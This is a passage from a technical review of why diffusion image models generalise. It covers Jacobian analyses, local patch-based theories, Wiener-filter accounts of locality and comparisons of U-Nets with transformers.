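In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) built a denoiser in which they could trace how the patterns arise. It represents an image as a sum of small learned features, most of which are short oriented edges when the training images are natural scenes. Each feature has a unit whose activity sets how much of that feature to add. The units influence one another through a learned matrix of connections, and the network updates all activities repeatedly until they settle. The ReLU in each update leaves most units at zero.

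Because the model is simple, its Jacobian splits into parts that are easy to interpret. A small change in the input first affects the active units whose features match it. The effect then spreads step by step through the connections, but only to other active units. Training on natural images produced strong connections between edge features that lie along a common line. A change at one point of a contour therefore spreads along the contour, while the inactive units beside the contour block the effect.

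This confinement explains the oscillations. When each unit in a chain affects its neighbours, the chain's eigenvectors are sine waves, like the standing waves of a string fixed at both ends. This also fits the earlier conjecture about ReLUs, since ReLUs determine which units are active and thus where the waves can occur.

On faces, about 30% of the units learned almost blank features that added nothing visible to the image, but disabling those units' connections made denoising much worse at high noise. The eigenvectors still followed contours afterwards, but no longer coordinated changes across the whole face, such as moving both eyes together. The intact model denoised about as well as a U-Net with the same number of parameters. Yun and colleagues suspect that U-Nets perform similar computations, but have not traced the mechanism in one.

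Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, averaged the activity of each channel in a U-Net (the output of one learned filter) over the image. In a network trained on ImageNet, the blocks that shrink the image spread activity over more channels, while the middle block and the blocks that enlarge the image again concentrated it in fewer. They infer that the network removes noise in these later blocks by suppressing channels that carry mostly noise. This resembles shrinkage in a sparse basis, but they did not connect the channels to the eigenvectors of the Jacobian.

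### Transformers without harmonic bases

Diffusion transformers are the main challenge to harmonic bases as a general explanation. They divide an image into pieces and use attention, which gives each piece a weighted combination of information from all the others. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang et al., 2024) compared a transformer with a standard colour U-Net that needed the same amount of computation, both working directly on pixels. With 10 training images, a few eigenvalues of the U-Net's Jacobian dominated, and their eigenvectors traced the input image. With 100,000 images, the U-Net's eigenvectors had harmonic patterns like those in the earlier study. The transformer's eigenvectors were sparse and irregular in both cases.

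The transformer nevertheless generalised at least as well as the U-Net by An and colleagues' measure, the gap between denoising performance on training and test images. Its gap was smaller at 1,000 and 10,000 training images, and both gaps were small at 100,000. A network therefore does not need harmonic bases to have a small gap. The gap is a limited measure, however, since a network that fits its training images less closely can also have a small one. Marion and Wu warn that controlled comparisons between architectures are delicate, and architectures matched for computation still differ in many other ways.

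The comparison also raises a problem for the Jacobian method. At 100,000 images the two networks denoised about equally well, but their Jacobians had different eigenvectors. If both networks were close to the best denoiser in their derivatives as well as their outputs, those eigenvectors would be similar. At least one network must therefore have inaccurate derivatives despite its low error, which is possible because two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes.

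Graikos and colleagues found that such differences can affect generated images. They studied three transformers trained on ImageNet, one small and two large, which denoise compressed codes of images instead of pixels. The models with better FID had larger leading eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle stages of generation, although their denoising errors were almost the same. Changing the training objective to strengthen the response to the most important patterns improved the generated images, as did changing it to weaken the response to random changes in the input, and doing both helped more. These results are consistent with the shrinkage account, in which a good denoiser keeps relevant patterns and suppresses the rest, but they do not require the patterns to be harmonic.

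An and colleagues propose that transformers have a different bias, towards local attention. With more training images, attention concentrated on nearby pixels, and restricting it to small windows in the early layers reduced the gap between training and test performance. Convolutional networks are similarly restricted by design because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

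## Locality and translation symmetry in convolutional networks

The small, shared filters of a convolutional network make it local, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of input pixels, and equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The empirical score has neither property, since it compares the whole noisy image with each training image at fixed positions. Kamb and Ganguli derived what a diffusion model generates if it approximates the empirical score as closely as these two constraints allow, then tested whether trained networks generate the same images.

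### The best denoiser under each constraint

A denoiser that is equivariant but not local can still use the whole image. The best such denoiser is the empirical denoiser for a training set enlarged to include every shifted copy of every image. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 shifted copies if pixels that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. The feedback that used to pull a sample onto a training image now pulls it onto a shifted training image, so the model can generate only these shifted copies.

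Locality has a larger effect. Let y(u) be the value of the noisy image y at pixel u, and let P_u y be the square patch of y around u. The denoiser's output at u may depend only on P_u y, so we can minimise the loss separately for each pixel and each possible content of its patch. The result is again a weighted mean of training images,

D(y)(u) = Σ_i w_i(u) x_i(u),

but the weights now compare patches:

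w_i(u) = exp(-‖P_u y - P_u x_i‖²/(2σ²)) / Σ_j exp(-‖P_u y - P_u x_j‖²/(2σ²)).

Kamb and Ganguli call a sampler that uses this denoiser the local score machine. Each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant parts of a sample can come from different training images. The patches around nearby pixels mostly overlap, so those pixels usually come from the same image. But every patch keeps its original position, so an eye from the upper left of a training face can only appear in the upper left of a generated face.

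With both constraints, the same function has to work at every position, and a pixel has no information about where it is. The mean then runs over all positions v as well as all training images:

D(y)(u) = Σ_i Σ_v w_{i,v}(u) x_i(v),

where w_{i,v}(u) is proportional to exp(-‖P_u y - P_v x_i‖²/(2σ²)) and the weights sum to one. This equivariant local score machine can put any training patch anywhere. It needs no training, only the training images and a window size for the patches.

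Small patches delay the collapse onto single training examples. The formula of Biroli and colleagues for independent Gaussian pixels predicts that whole CIFAR-10 images collapse at a noise level of about 12 standard deviations of the data. A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values instead of 3,072, and the formula predicts that it collapses at about 0.9 standard deviations when compared with the 50,000 training patches at the same location, and at about 0.6 when compared with the 51 million patches at all locations. The formula was derived for high dimensions, so the patch figures are rough, but they suggest that locality delays the collapse much more than equivariance does.

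### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if a sample converges as the noise goes to zero, the finished image must be locally consistent. This means that each pixel has exactly the same value as the centre of the training patch closest to the patch around that pixel. For the local machine, only training patches at the same location are candidates. Kamb and Ganguli call such an image a patch mosaic.

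The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every training patch is then all black or all white, and the closest match to any patch is the one with the colour of most of its nine pixels. An image is therefore locally consistent if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. A single black pixel on a white background fails this test, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. A straight border between a black and a white region is consistent, because a pixel beside the border has the same colour as six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself.

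Small islands are also consistent if their corners are rounded. A 4 by 4 black square without its four corner pixels is consistent on a white background, since each of its 12 pixels has at least five black pixels in its patch. A 32 by 32 image fits 36 such islands at least one pixel apart, and each can be present or absent. These arrangements alone give 2^36 images, or about 69 billion, from a training set of two. The number grows exponentially with the area of the image.

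If white is +1 and black is -1, the denoiser for this example is

D(y)(u) = tanh(S_u/σ²),

where S_u is the sum of the nine noisy values around u. This is the tanh denoiser of the two training points on a line, with the single value y replaced by a sum. When five of the nine values are +1 and four are -1, S_u is 1. At σ = 3 the denoiser returns 0.11, so the pixel is still undecided, but at σ = 0.5 it returns 0.999. A majority of one is then enough to fix the colour. A model that follows the empirical score has to choose between black and white for the whole image, and an even grey becomes unstable when σ falls to 32. With 3 by 3 patches this happens only at σ = 3, and different regions can choose differently.

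Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, trained a small convolutional network on these two images, and it did generate patchworks of black and white regions. Early in generation, correlations between pixels spread outwards as heat spreads through a solid. Later, each patch moved independently to the nearest training patch. Neogi and Iqbal calculate that the final range of the correlations is proportional to the window's width. The same early spreading appeared in a network trained on handwritten digits, except at large distances.

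If the true distribution contained only the two uniform images, every mosaic would be an error, so the new images that locality guarantees in this example would not be faithful to the distribution. A mosaic can resemble a fresh sample from p only to the extent that distant regions of real images are independent once their surroundings are known.

### Predicting what trained networks generate

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on U-Nets and on a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers. The ResNet had eight layers, and each output pixel could depend on at most a 17 by 17 patch of input pixels. None of the networks had attention or normalisation layers, which could carry information across the whole image. They trained the networks on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces, at 32 by 32 pixels).

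The theory does not determine the window size, so they measured it. At each noise level they compared the network's output with the theory's for a range of window sizes and chose the size that typically fitted best. The windows were large at the start of generation and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels for the last few steps. They then gave the theory and the network the same 100 noise patterns and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², where one is a perfect match.

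| Training images | Network | Equivariant local | Local | Empirical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

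The better of the two local machines reached between 0.89 and 0.96. CIFAR-10 is the most informative case because its images vary so much. On FashionMNIST, even a sampler that only copies training images reached 0.68 to 0.80. The match also depended on how many steps the network's sampler took. With 20 steps instead of 150, the best value for the CIFAR-10 U-Net fell from 0.90 to 0.82, although the theory's sampler used 20 steps in both cases. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

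The U-Net trained on faces is the only network in the table that the local machine predicted better than the equivariant machine did. Its receptive field covers the whole image, so it can determine each pixel's position, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the dataset. The ResNet cannot do this in the middle of the image, and its faces were less structured.

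### The role of image borders

Most convolutional networks surround an image with zeros so that the filters can operate at its edge. This breaks exact equivariance, because any of these zeros in a pixel's patch indicate how far the pixel is from the border. Kamb and Ganguli included this boundary effect in the equivariant machine. A patch in the interior can match training patches from anywhere in the interior, while a patch at an edge can match only those at the same distance from that edge. A corner patch can match only patches from its exact location.

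Circular padding removes the image border by joining opposite edges, so training ResNets with it shows how much the border matters. On MNIST, both the network and the theory then generated something more like a texture of pen strokes than separate digits. The theory matched the network less well than before, at 0.77, but the empirical score reached only 0.15. On CIFAR-10, the theory's match hardly changed. For digits, at least, the border helps keep the patches in a stable arrangement.

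### Why extra limbs appear

The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves or shoes with two toes. The theory produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so regions further apart than that cannot influence each other directly. Each region develops into a leg or a gap without information about how many legs the rest of the image contains.

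Aithal and colleagues attributed wrong counts to interpolation between neighbouring modes of the data. The locality account is more specific because it predicts which noise pattern leads to which mistake. However, Kamb and Ganguli illustrate it with examples and do not measure how often it correctly predicts a wrong count. The account also applies most directly to networks without attention, whereas the large image generators known for producing hands with six fingers usually have attention.

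### Networks with attention

Attention lets distant parts of an image influence each other in a single step, which violates the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared the equivariant local machine with a pretrained U-Net with attention on CIFAR-10. They kept the window sizes measured on the ResNet, so no part of the theory was fitted to the U-Net. The median r² was 0.77 for the equivariant local machine and 0.48 for the empirical score.

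Some of the network's images closely matched the theory's and were just as incoherent. Others showed a recognisable object that the theory had not predicted. In the largest group, the network seemed to form an object from part of the theory's mosaic, often by smoothing the background and separating the object from it. The local theory thus predicts much of the layout and colour of these images but not their recognisable objects.

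*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network whose final layer is attention. They conclude that attention makes the arrangement of local features consistent across the whole image, and they confirmed this on a dataset designed to test it. This is still far from a theory of standard networks, which have attention in many layers.

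Much of the attention in large models may be local. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) describes replacing every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion with one limited to windows 13 positions wide. The modified model still generated coherent images of high visual quality. Information can travel further than one window by passing through several layers, so the model is not local in Kamb and Ganguli's sense.

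Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, arrived at a similar theory from measurements of trained networks. They compared two U-Nets and two transformers with the empirical denoiser on CIFAR-10. All four networks matched it at low and high noise and differed from it in similar ways at intermediate noise. They then measured how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. In one of the U-Nets, a 3 by 3 patch accounted for half of the total response at σ = 0.03, while a 13 by 13 patch was needed to account for half at σ = 30. The other U-Net and a transformer showed the same trend.

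Niedoba and colleagues' denoiser calculates the weighted mean for a whole patch and averages the results where patches overlap, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's formula keeps only the central pixel. Niedoba and colleagues also compare patches only at the same location, which they found particularly helpful for faces. In one version, the patch shapes follow the network's measured response instead of being square.

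Starting from the same 1,000 noise patterns, this version generated images with an average SSCD similarity of 0.55 to those of the networks. The empirical denoiser and a Gaussian fitted to the training images both reached 0.34. The patch-based samples had the right layout, such as a brown-haired person against a blue background, but also obvious flaws. Small errors in the middle of generation add up by the end.

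The weights specify which training patches influence each pixel, so they could help trace an image to its sources. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses Kamb and Ganguli's weights for this. However, a large weight only indicates similarity at one stage of generation. The output might be almost the same without that training image, as Dai and Gifford found with nearest neighbours.

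### A linear filter predicts almost as well

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, put these patch-based denoisers into one framework. Each denoiser is a collection of weighted means, and its designer chooses which input pixels to compare, which output pixels each mean contributes to, and which images it averages. They tested the existing denoisers against a strong U-Net with attention, again starting from the same 1,000 noise patterns. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

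| Denoiser | r² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Another U-Net | 0.93 | 0.015 |
| Patches with tuned weights and extra images | 0.76 | 0.037 |
| Linear filter | 0.72 | 0.055 |
| Patches shaped by network response | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Equivariant local | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| Local | 0.58 | 0.072 |
| Empirical | -0.14 | 0.179 |

The linear filter is the Gaussian denoiser that Wang and colleagues compared with their face networks. It contains no patches and copies nothing, yet its r² was higher than that of either of Kamb and Ganguli's machines. It also had a lower squared error than both, though not lower than the version with patches shaped by the network's response. Its images were oversaturated. Kamb and Ganguli used only the empirical score as a baseline, and a linear filter would have been a stronger one. A high r² shows that a theory predicts the broad layout and colours of an image,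 but several mechanisms could produce these.

The values in the two tables are not directly comparable. The network in the second table has attention, and the two studies may have used different measures, since a negative r² cannot be a squared correlation. But the gap between the patch theories and a second network is large. Niedoba and colleagues narrowed this gap by training the weights to imitate a U-Net, so that pixels near the centre of a patch could count for more than those at its edge. They also added synthetic images to the training set. The resulting images still looked much like those of the untuned version, with fine-grained artefacts and little overall coherence.

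In another experiment, Niedoba and colleagues tested shifts directly by adding shifted copies of the training images to the set over which a patch denoiser averages. This improved the denoiser's match to a U-Net at low noise, but as the noise increased, several kinds of added image became unhelpful or harmful. Only mirror images and synthetic images helped consistently. The researchers suggest that small patches of an altered image still look natural, while large patches show that something is in the wrong place.

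These tests used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, mostly with a single subject. The equivariant machine must compare every patch of a sample with every patch of the training set, and Niedoba and colleagues left it out of their experiments at 64 by 64 partly because of the computation this requires. Nobody has yet shown that the theory predicts individual images of complex scenes at high resolution.

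### Discrete data

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived the corresponding formula for data made of discrete symbols, such as pixels with K possible grey levels. In their main case, each pixel keeps its value with probability α, and otherwise the noise replaces it with a random one of the K levels. The best local and equivariant denoiser again averages over all training patches. The weight of a patch that differs from the noisy patch in m pixels is proportional to

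exp(-βm), with β = log(1 + αK/(1 - α)).

For black and white images at α = 0.5, β is log 3, so each mismatched pixel divides the weight by 3. At α = 0.9, when much less noise remains, each one divides the weight by 19.

Bechara and colleagues trained small networks with a fixed window size, so they did not have to calibrate it. They compared the networks' predictions with the formula's for single pixels, not finished images. With 5,000 black and white digits and 3 by 3 windows, the network and the formula gave the highest probability to the same value for 99.6% of pixels. For CIFAR-10 with eight grey levels and 7 by 7 windows, they agreed on 82.5% of pixels, and the predicted probabilities differed much more.

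The amount of data per possible patch explains this decline. A black and white 3 by 3 patch has only 512 possible forms, and 5,000 digits contain almost four million patches. A 7 by 7 patch with eight grey levels has about 10^44 possible forms, so nearly every noisy patch is unlike anything in the training set. The formula then relies on the few nearest training patches, as the empirical score relies on the nearest training image, but the network does not. Six times as much data reduced the discrepancy at large windows by less than a third. Bechara and colleagues conclude that the theory is incomplete.

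The missing part is easier to see in masked diffusion, where the noise hides some pixels and leaves the rest untouched. Because the visible pixels are certain to be correct, the best denoiser uses only training patches that match all of them. In the example with one black and one white training image, a patch that shows both colours matches neither image, so the formula is undefined, although real networks still produce an output.

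A modified formula that tolerates mismatches, with β fitted to each network, described the networks much better in most cases. For CIFAR-10 with four grey levels and 5 by 5 windows, the KL divergence between network and formula fell from 1.49 to 0.05. Fitting β could not by itself produce such a match. In a check on digits, the divergence was about 20 times as large after Bechara and colleagues shuffled which central pixel belonged to which patch. Nothing in the noise process justifies the tolerance for mismatches, so it must come from the network or its training, which means that locality and equivariance alone do not explain how masked models generalise.

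### What determines the window size

For ordinary image models, the window size at each noise level must still be measured, because Kamb and Ganguli have no way of predicting it. They suggest that as the noise falls, the noisy training set splits into more and more separate clusters, which a network would need many parameters to represent. Smaller patches split at lower noise levels, so a network may use the largest window whose patches it can still represent without too many parameters.

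Niedoba and colleagues point to the training objective instead. On noisy training images, the patch-based mean nearly equals the empirical denoiser at low noise, because even a small patch identifies its source image. The two also agree at high noise, where both average over almost the whole training set. A local denoiser therefore has a noticeably higher loss only at intermediate noise levels. During generation, the sample is no longer a noisy copy of a training image, and the two denoisers lead to different results.

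Convolution cannot fully explain the small windows. It limits the ResNet to 17 by 17 pixels, but the U-Net can use the entire image at every step, and its best-fitting window still shrinks to 3 by 3. Transformers have no convolutional constraint, yet their output also depends mostly on nearby pixels when the noise is low.

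## Whether locality comes from the network or from the data

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks learn their small windows from the training images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, but a pixel's value is little help in predicting distant ones. A good denoiser should therefore rely mostly on nearby pixels, whatever its architecture. If this is right, the window size at each noise level should be computable from the statistics of the images, with no need to measure it on a trained network.

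### The Wiener filter

The argument starts from the best linear denoiser, the one that Wang and colleagues compared with their face networks. Engineers call it the Wiener filter. Suppose the average image is zero, and let the denoiser multiply the noisy image y by a matrix W. The mean squared error E‖Wy - x‖² is smallest when

W E[yyᵀ] = E[xyᵀ].

Because the noise is independent of the clean image x, E[xyᵀ] is the covariance matrix C of the clean pixels and E[yyᵀ] is C + σ²I. The solution is

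W = C(C + σ²I)^(-1).

Each row of W contains the weights that combine all the input pixels into one output pixel. These weights depend only on the noise level and the covariance of the pixels, not on the network's architecture.

A simple example has two pixels, each with variance 1, whose correlation is ρ. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and the filter keeps a fraction (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + σ²) of the sum and (1 - ρ)/(1 - ρ + σ²) of the difference. A pixel's weight on itself is the average of these two fractions, and its weight on its neighbour is half the gap between them. For ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the fractions are 0.66 and 0.09, so the weights are 0.37 on the pixel itself and 0.28 on its neighbour. For ρ = 0.1 and the same σ², the weights are 0.50 and 0.03, so the neighbour has little effect.

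The weights also depend on the noise level. With ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.01, they are 0.95 and 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable and the neighbour adds little. In a long row of pixels whose correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each step, the weights also shrink by a constant factor per step. They fall to a tenth of the pixel's own weight after about 20 pixels at σ = 10 and 5 pixels at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1, even the nearest neighbour gets less than a tenth. The window shrinks as the noise falls, as it does in trained networks, although this denoiser contains no convolution.

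The sum and difference correspond to principal components, the uncorrelated patterns found from the data's covariance matrix. The filter multiplies a component of variance λ by λ/(λ + σ²). In varied photographs, the components resemble waves and the slow waves have the most variance, so the filter blurs the image. In a more specialised dataset, the components and the filter can look quite different.

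### What trained networks respond to

Lukoianov and colleagues compared the Wiener filter with the Jacobians of trained networks. They call the row of the Jacobian for a single output pixel a sensitivity field. On CIFAR-10, they averaged the central pixel's field over 32 images for a U-Net without attention and for a diffusion transformer. The two networks' fields resembled each other and the corresponding row of the filter, but they judged this by eye and give no measure of the similarity. Networks trained to predict the noise instead of the clean image had much smaller fields at high noise, which Lukoianov and colleagues attribute to numerical error.

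The pattern was different for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Every face in it has the same size and position, so a pixel in one eye is strongly correlated with pixels in the other. A U-Net trained on it had sensitivity fields that linked the two eyes and changed shape from one output pixel to another. Identical square patches at every position cannot describe such fields.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which they altered the training data. They added a pattern in the shape of the letter W to every CIFAR-10 image,

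x' = x + γcs,

where s is one on the W and zero elsewhere, c is a random colour drawn separately for each image, and γ is the strength of the pattern. Each colour value in c lies between -1 and 1 and averages to zero, so the mean image stays the same. But all the pixels of the W now vary together. A U-Net trained from scratch on the edited images developed a W in its sensitivity field once the noise was low enough.

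The Wiener filter predicts when this should happen. If the W covers N pixels, the filter keeps a fraction

γ²N/(γ²N + 3σ²)

of the pattern. For γ = 0.1 and a W of 100 pixels, the fraction at σ = 0.5 is 57%, even though the noise in each pixel is almost nine times as strong as the pattern. The filter can detect such a faint pattern because 100 pixels carry the same colour. Lukoianov and colleagues describe their edits as imperceptible. That suits γ = 0.1 better than the stronger version, γ = 0.5, which can shift a value by a quarter of the full range even on a scale from -1 to 1.

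The same U-Net architecture learned a nonlocal field from edited data, so convolution does not force a U-Net to be local. This result applies to networks whose receptive field covers the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet has a receptive field limited to 17 by 17 pixels, so it could not have learned a wider W.

### Predicting generated images from the covariance

If the covariance determines the windows, using it to set them should also improve predictions of what a network generates. Lukoianov and colleagues kept Kamb and Ganguli's weighted mean over training images but replaced the square patches. For each output pixel, their version compares only the input pixels whose Wiener weight exceeds 2% of the largest weight in the row (0.5% for MNIST and FashionMNIST). The mask can have any shape and differs from pixel to pixel. They left out equivariance because adding it did not improve the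 results.

They then generated 128 images with each method, starting from the same noise as a trained U-Net. The table gives the average r², which can be negative here because it compares the squared error with the variance of the network's image. AFHQ is a set of animal faces.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | AFHQ | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
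| Masks from the covariance | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Empirical denoiser | -0.55 | 0.40 | -1.24 | 0.19 | -0.14 |

The covariance masks did best on all five datasets, and on CelebA-HQ they preserved the eyes, which square patches erased. The paper's introduction states that the plain Wiener filter outperforms all recent methods based on the empirical denoiser, but Kamb and Ganguli's patches did slightly better on CelebA-HQ. In the first version of the paper, the patches of Niedoba and colleagues also beat the filter on CIFAR-10, with 0.52, but the later version omits them.

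The CIFAR-10 values are also unstable. In a separate test on 16 images, the Wiener filter reached 0.67 instead of 0.41. The masks still have one adjustable threshold. Raising it from 2% to 5% improved the match on CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.77 in another test, but halved the match on MNIST.

On handwritten digits, every method stayed below 0.5, while a second network reached 0.97, so the covariance leaves out most of what determines a digit. Although the masks best predict the network's images, their samples are less novel than the network's. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest training image was 0.040 for samples from the masks and 0.079 for samples from a trained network.

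### How close trained denoisers are to linear ones

Earlier studies had found that trained denoisers behave almost linearly. Xiang Li, Yixiang Dai and Qing Qu reported in 2024 that networks closely approximate the best denoiser for a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training set. The match was closest at high noise and in networks that generalise. Binxu Wang and John Vastola found the same agreement at high noise, in theory and in experiments.

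A sampler that used the Wiener filter at every noise level and added no randomness along the way would be a linear map from noise to image. Along a principal component of variance λ, it would multiply the starting value by

√(λ/(λ + S²)),

where S is the initial noise level. As the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* explains, the amount of a feature in the final image then depends on how much of it the initial noise happened to contain. This fits the later finding of Wang and colleagues that a linear denoiser accounts for much of the agreement between networks trained on separate data.

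At high noise, however, every accurate denoiser is nearly linear, including the empirical one, so a network's near-linearity there is not evidence of a bias. For the training points -1 and +1, the empirical denoiser returns 0.32 at σ = 3 and y = 3, and the linear one returns 0.30. The two differ widely at σ = 0.3, so which one a network resembles matters only at lower noise.

At lower noise, trained networks are also clearly nonlinear. A linear denoiser applies the same weights to every image, whereas the U-Nets of Kadkhodaie and colleagues adapted to the contours of each face. Averaging sensitivity fields over 32 images hides this adaptation. The covariance can explain the average size of the region a denoiser is sensitive to, but not how the denoiser adapts to edges in a particular image. Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that treating the field as the same for all images is a strong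 assumption, and that deep networks can learn statistics beyond the covariance.

### Transformers and physical lattices

Transformers are a natural test because they have no built-in locality. The one in Lukoianov and colleagues' experiment still became local. An and colleagues also observed that attention becomes more local with more training images, as expected if the network learns locality from data. But their transformers benefited from imposed attention windows, so built-in locality can evidently help a network that would otherwise have to learn it.

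Physical simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the rule that produces the data is known. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Identification of Critical Regions via Flow Matching–Based Monte Carlo Initialization*, used the XY model, a square lattice with an arrow at every site. Its energy depends only on the angles between neighbouring arrows. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. They trained both networks on the same 2,500 simulated 32 by 32 lattices per temperature, with the same optimiser and number of passes through the data.

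The U-Net reproduced the physical behaviour better than the transformer at the lattice size used for training, and its advantage was greater on 64 by 64 lattices, which neither network had seen. The U-Net had 215,000 parameters, while the transformer had 1.26 million. Lee and Wang argue that this difference does not make the comparison unfair, because the transformer needs the extra parameters to learn locality from scratch. However, they tested only one transformer at one training-set size, so the experiment cannot show whether the transformer would match the U-Net if given more data.

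On the 64 by 64 lattices, the correlations between the same U-Net's arrows matched the simulation up to about 19 sites and then diverged from it, most visibly near the phase transition temperature. Lee and Wang calculate that the network's receptive field has a radius of 19 sites and attribute the divergence mainly to this limit. Their calculation counts only the convolutions, but the network's lowest-resolution layers also use attention, which can link any two sites. They suggest that this attention may become unreliable at distances that were absent from training.

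*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics* (2026) reports a case where the transformer did better. The data come from the Ising model, a lattice whose sites each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. On 10 by 10 lattices, a transformer reproduced the slow decay of correlations with distance, while a network that passed information only between neighbours, through a limited number of layers, did not. Built-in locality thus helps a network learn short-range structure from limited data, but hurts when the data contain dependencies beyond the network's range.

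### Changing the network while keeping the data

The W experiment changed the data and kept the architecture. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network. More pooling gives each output pixel a larger receptive field. Networks with too large a field produced exact copies of training images, and those with too small a field produced badly distorted samples. If locality came from the data alone, the networks with large fields should have learned to ignore distant pixels and generated new images too.

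The paper concludes that neither the statistics of the data nor the locality of the denoiser is enough to explain new images. Some local convolutional networks in its experiments still produced copies or heavy blur, so the size of the receptive field is not the only architectural property that matters. Pooling layers also change more than the receptive field, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to receptive field size.

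Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment with shuffled face images separates the two explanations more clearly. Shuffling the pixels only reorders the rows and columns of C, so the Wiener filter's error stays the same. Their U-Net did much worse on the shuffled images, so its architecture favours correlations between neighbouring pixels. A transformer that treats each pixel as a separate token and learns the positions from scratch should perform almost as well on shuffled images, but none of these studies trained one on them.

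*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) restricts each image patch's attention to a small radius in two large pretrained transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3, without retraining them. Comparing the restricted and original models at different noise levels can show when a transformer needs distant information, although the restricted models are only approximately local.

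The training objective can also affect locality. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) proposes masking during training and analyses its effect for Gaussian data and a linear denoiser. The masking weakens the correlations between different pixels in the effective covariance matrix, which changes the range of the filter even though the images and the network stay the same.

### What the data cannot decide

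The Wiener filter is not the only denoiser that depends solely on the training data. So does the empirical denoiser, and it is not local. Halfway between two training images that differ by δ_q at pixel q, with all other images too far away to matter, a unit change in input pixel r changes its output at pixel q by

δ_q δ_r/(4σ²).

If the images differ by 0.5 in a typical pixel and σ is 0.1, this is about 6 for every pair of pixels, however far apart they are. By comparison, no weight in a Wiener filter exceeds one. Lukoianov and colleagues also computed the empirical denoiser's sensitivity on CIFAR-10. It resembled the trained networks' sensitivity only at high noise and became extremely large at low noise.

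They argue that networks avoid this behaviour because, at low noise, the noisy copies of a training image stay close to it, so training almost never includes points near an unseen image. When they added a little noise to CIFAR-10 test images, a trained network removed it and kept most of the coarse structure, whereas the empirical denoiser replaced each image with its nearest training image. Like the Wiener filter, the network keeps the components that stand out from the noise.

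Training examples do not determine a network's output for inputs far from any of them. Something in the architecture or the optimiser has to make the output vary smoothly from the regions covered in training instead of returning the nearest training image, and that preference is an inductive bias. Given this preference, correlations in the data largely determine which pixels the network combines, whether near or far apart. The architecture still limits which combinations the network can represent and affects how many examples it needs to find them. The optimiser may supply part of the preference, since networks learn means and covariances before finer details.

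## Training time, learning rate and batch size

What a diffusion model generates depends on when training stops. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets for millions of steps and found that they begin to generate good new faces after about the same number of steps whatever the size of the training set, while the number of steps before they begin to copy training faces is proportional to that size.

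### The window between good samples and copies

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of celebrity faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss on a random batch of images. Their batches had at most 512 images. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces, computed the FID against test faces, and used the nearest-neighbour ratio to count copies of training images.

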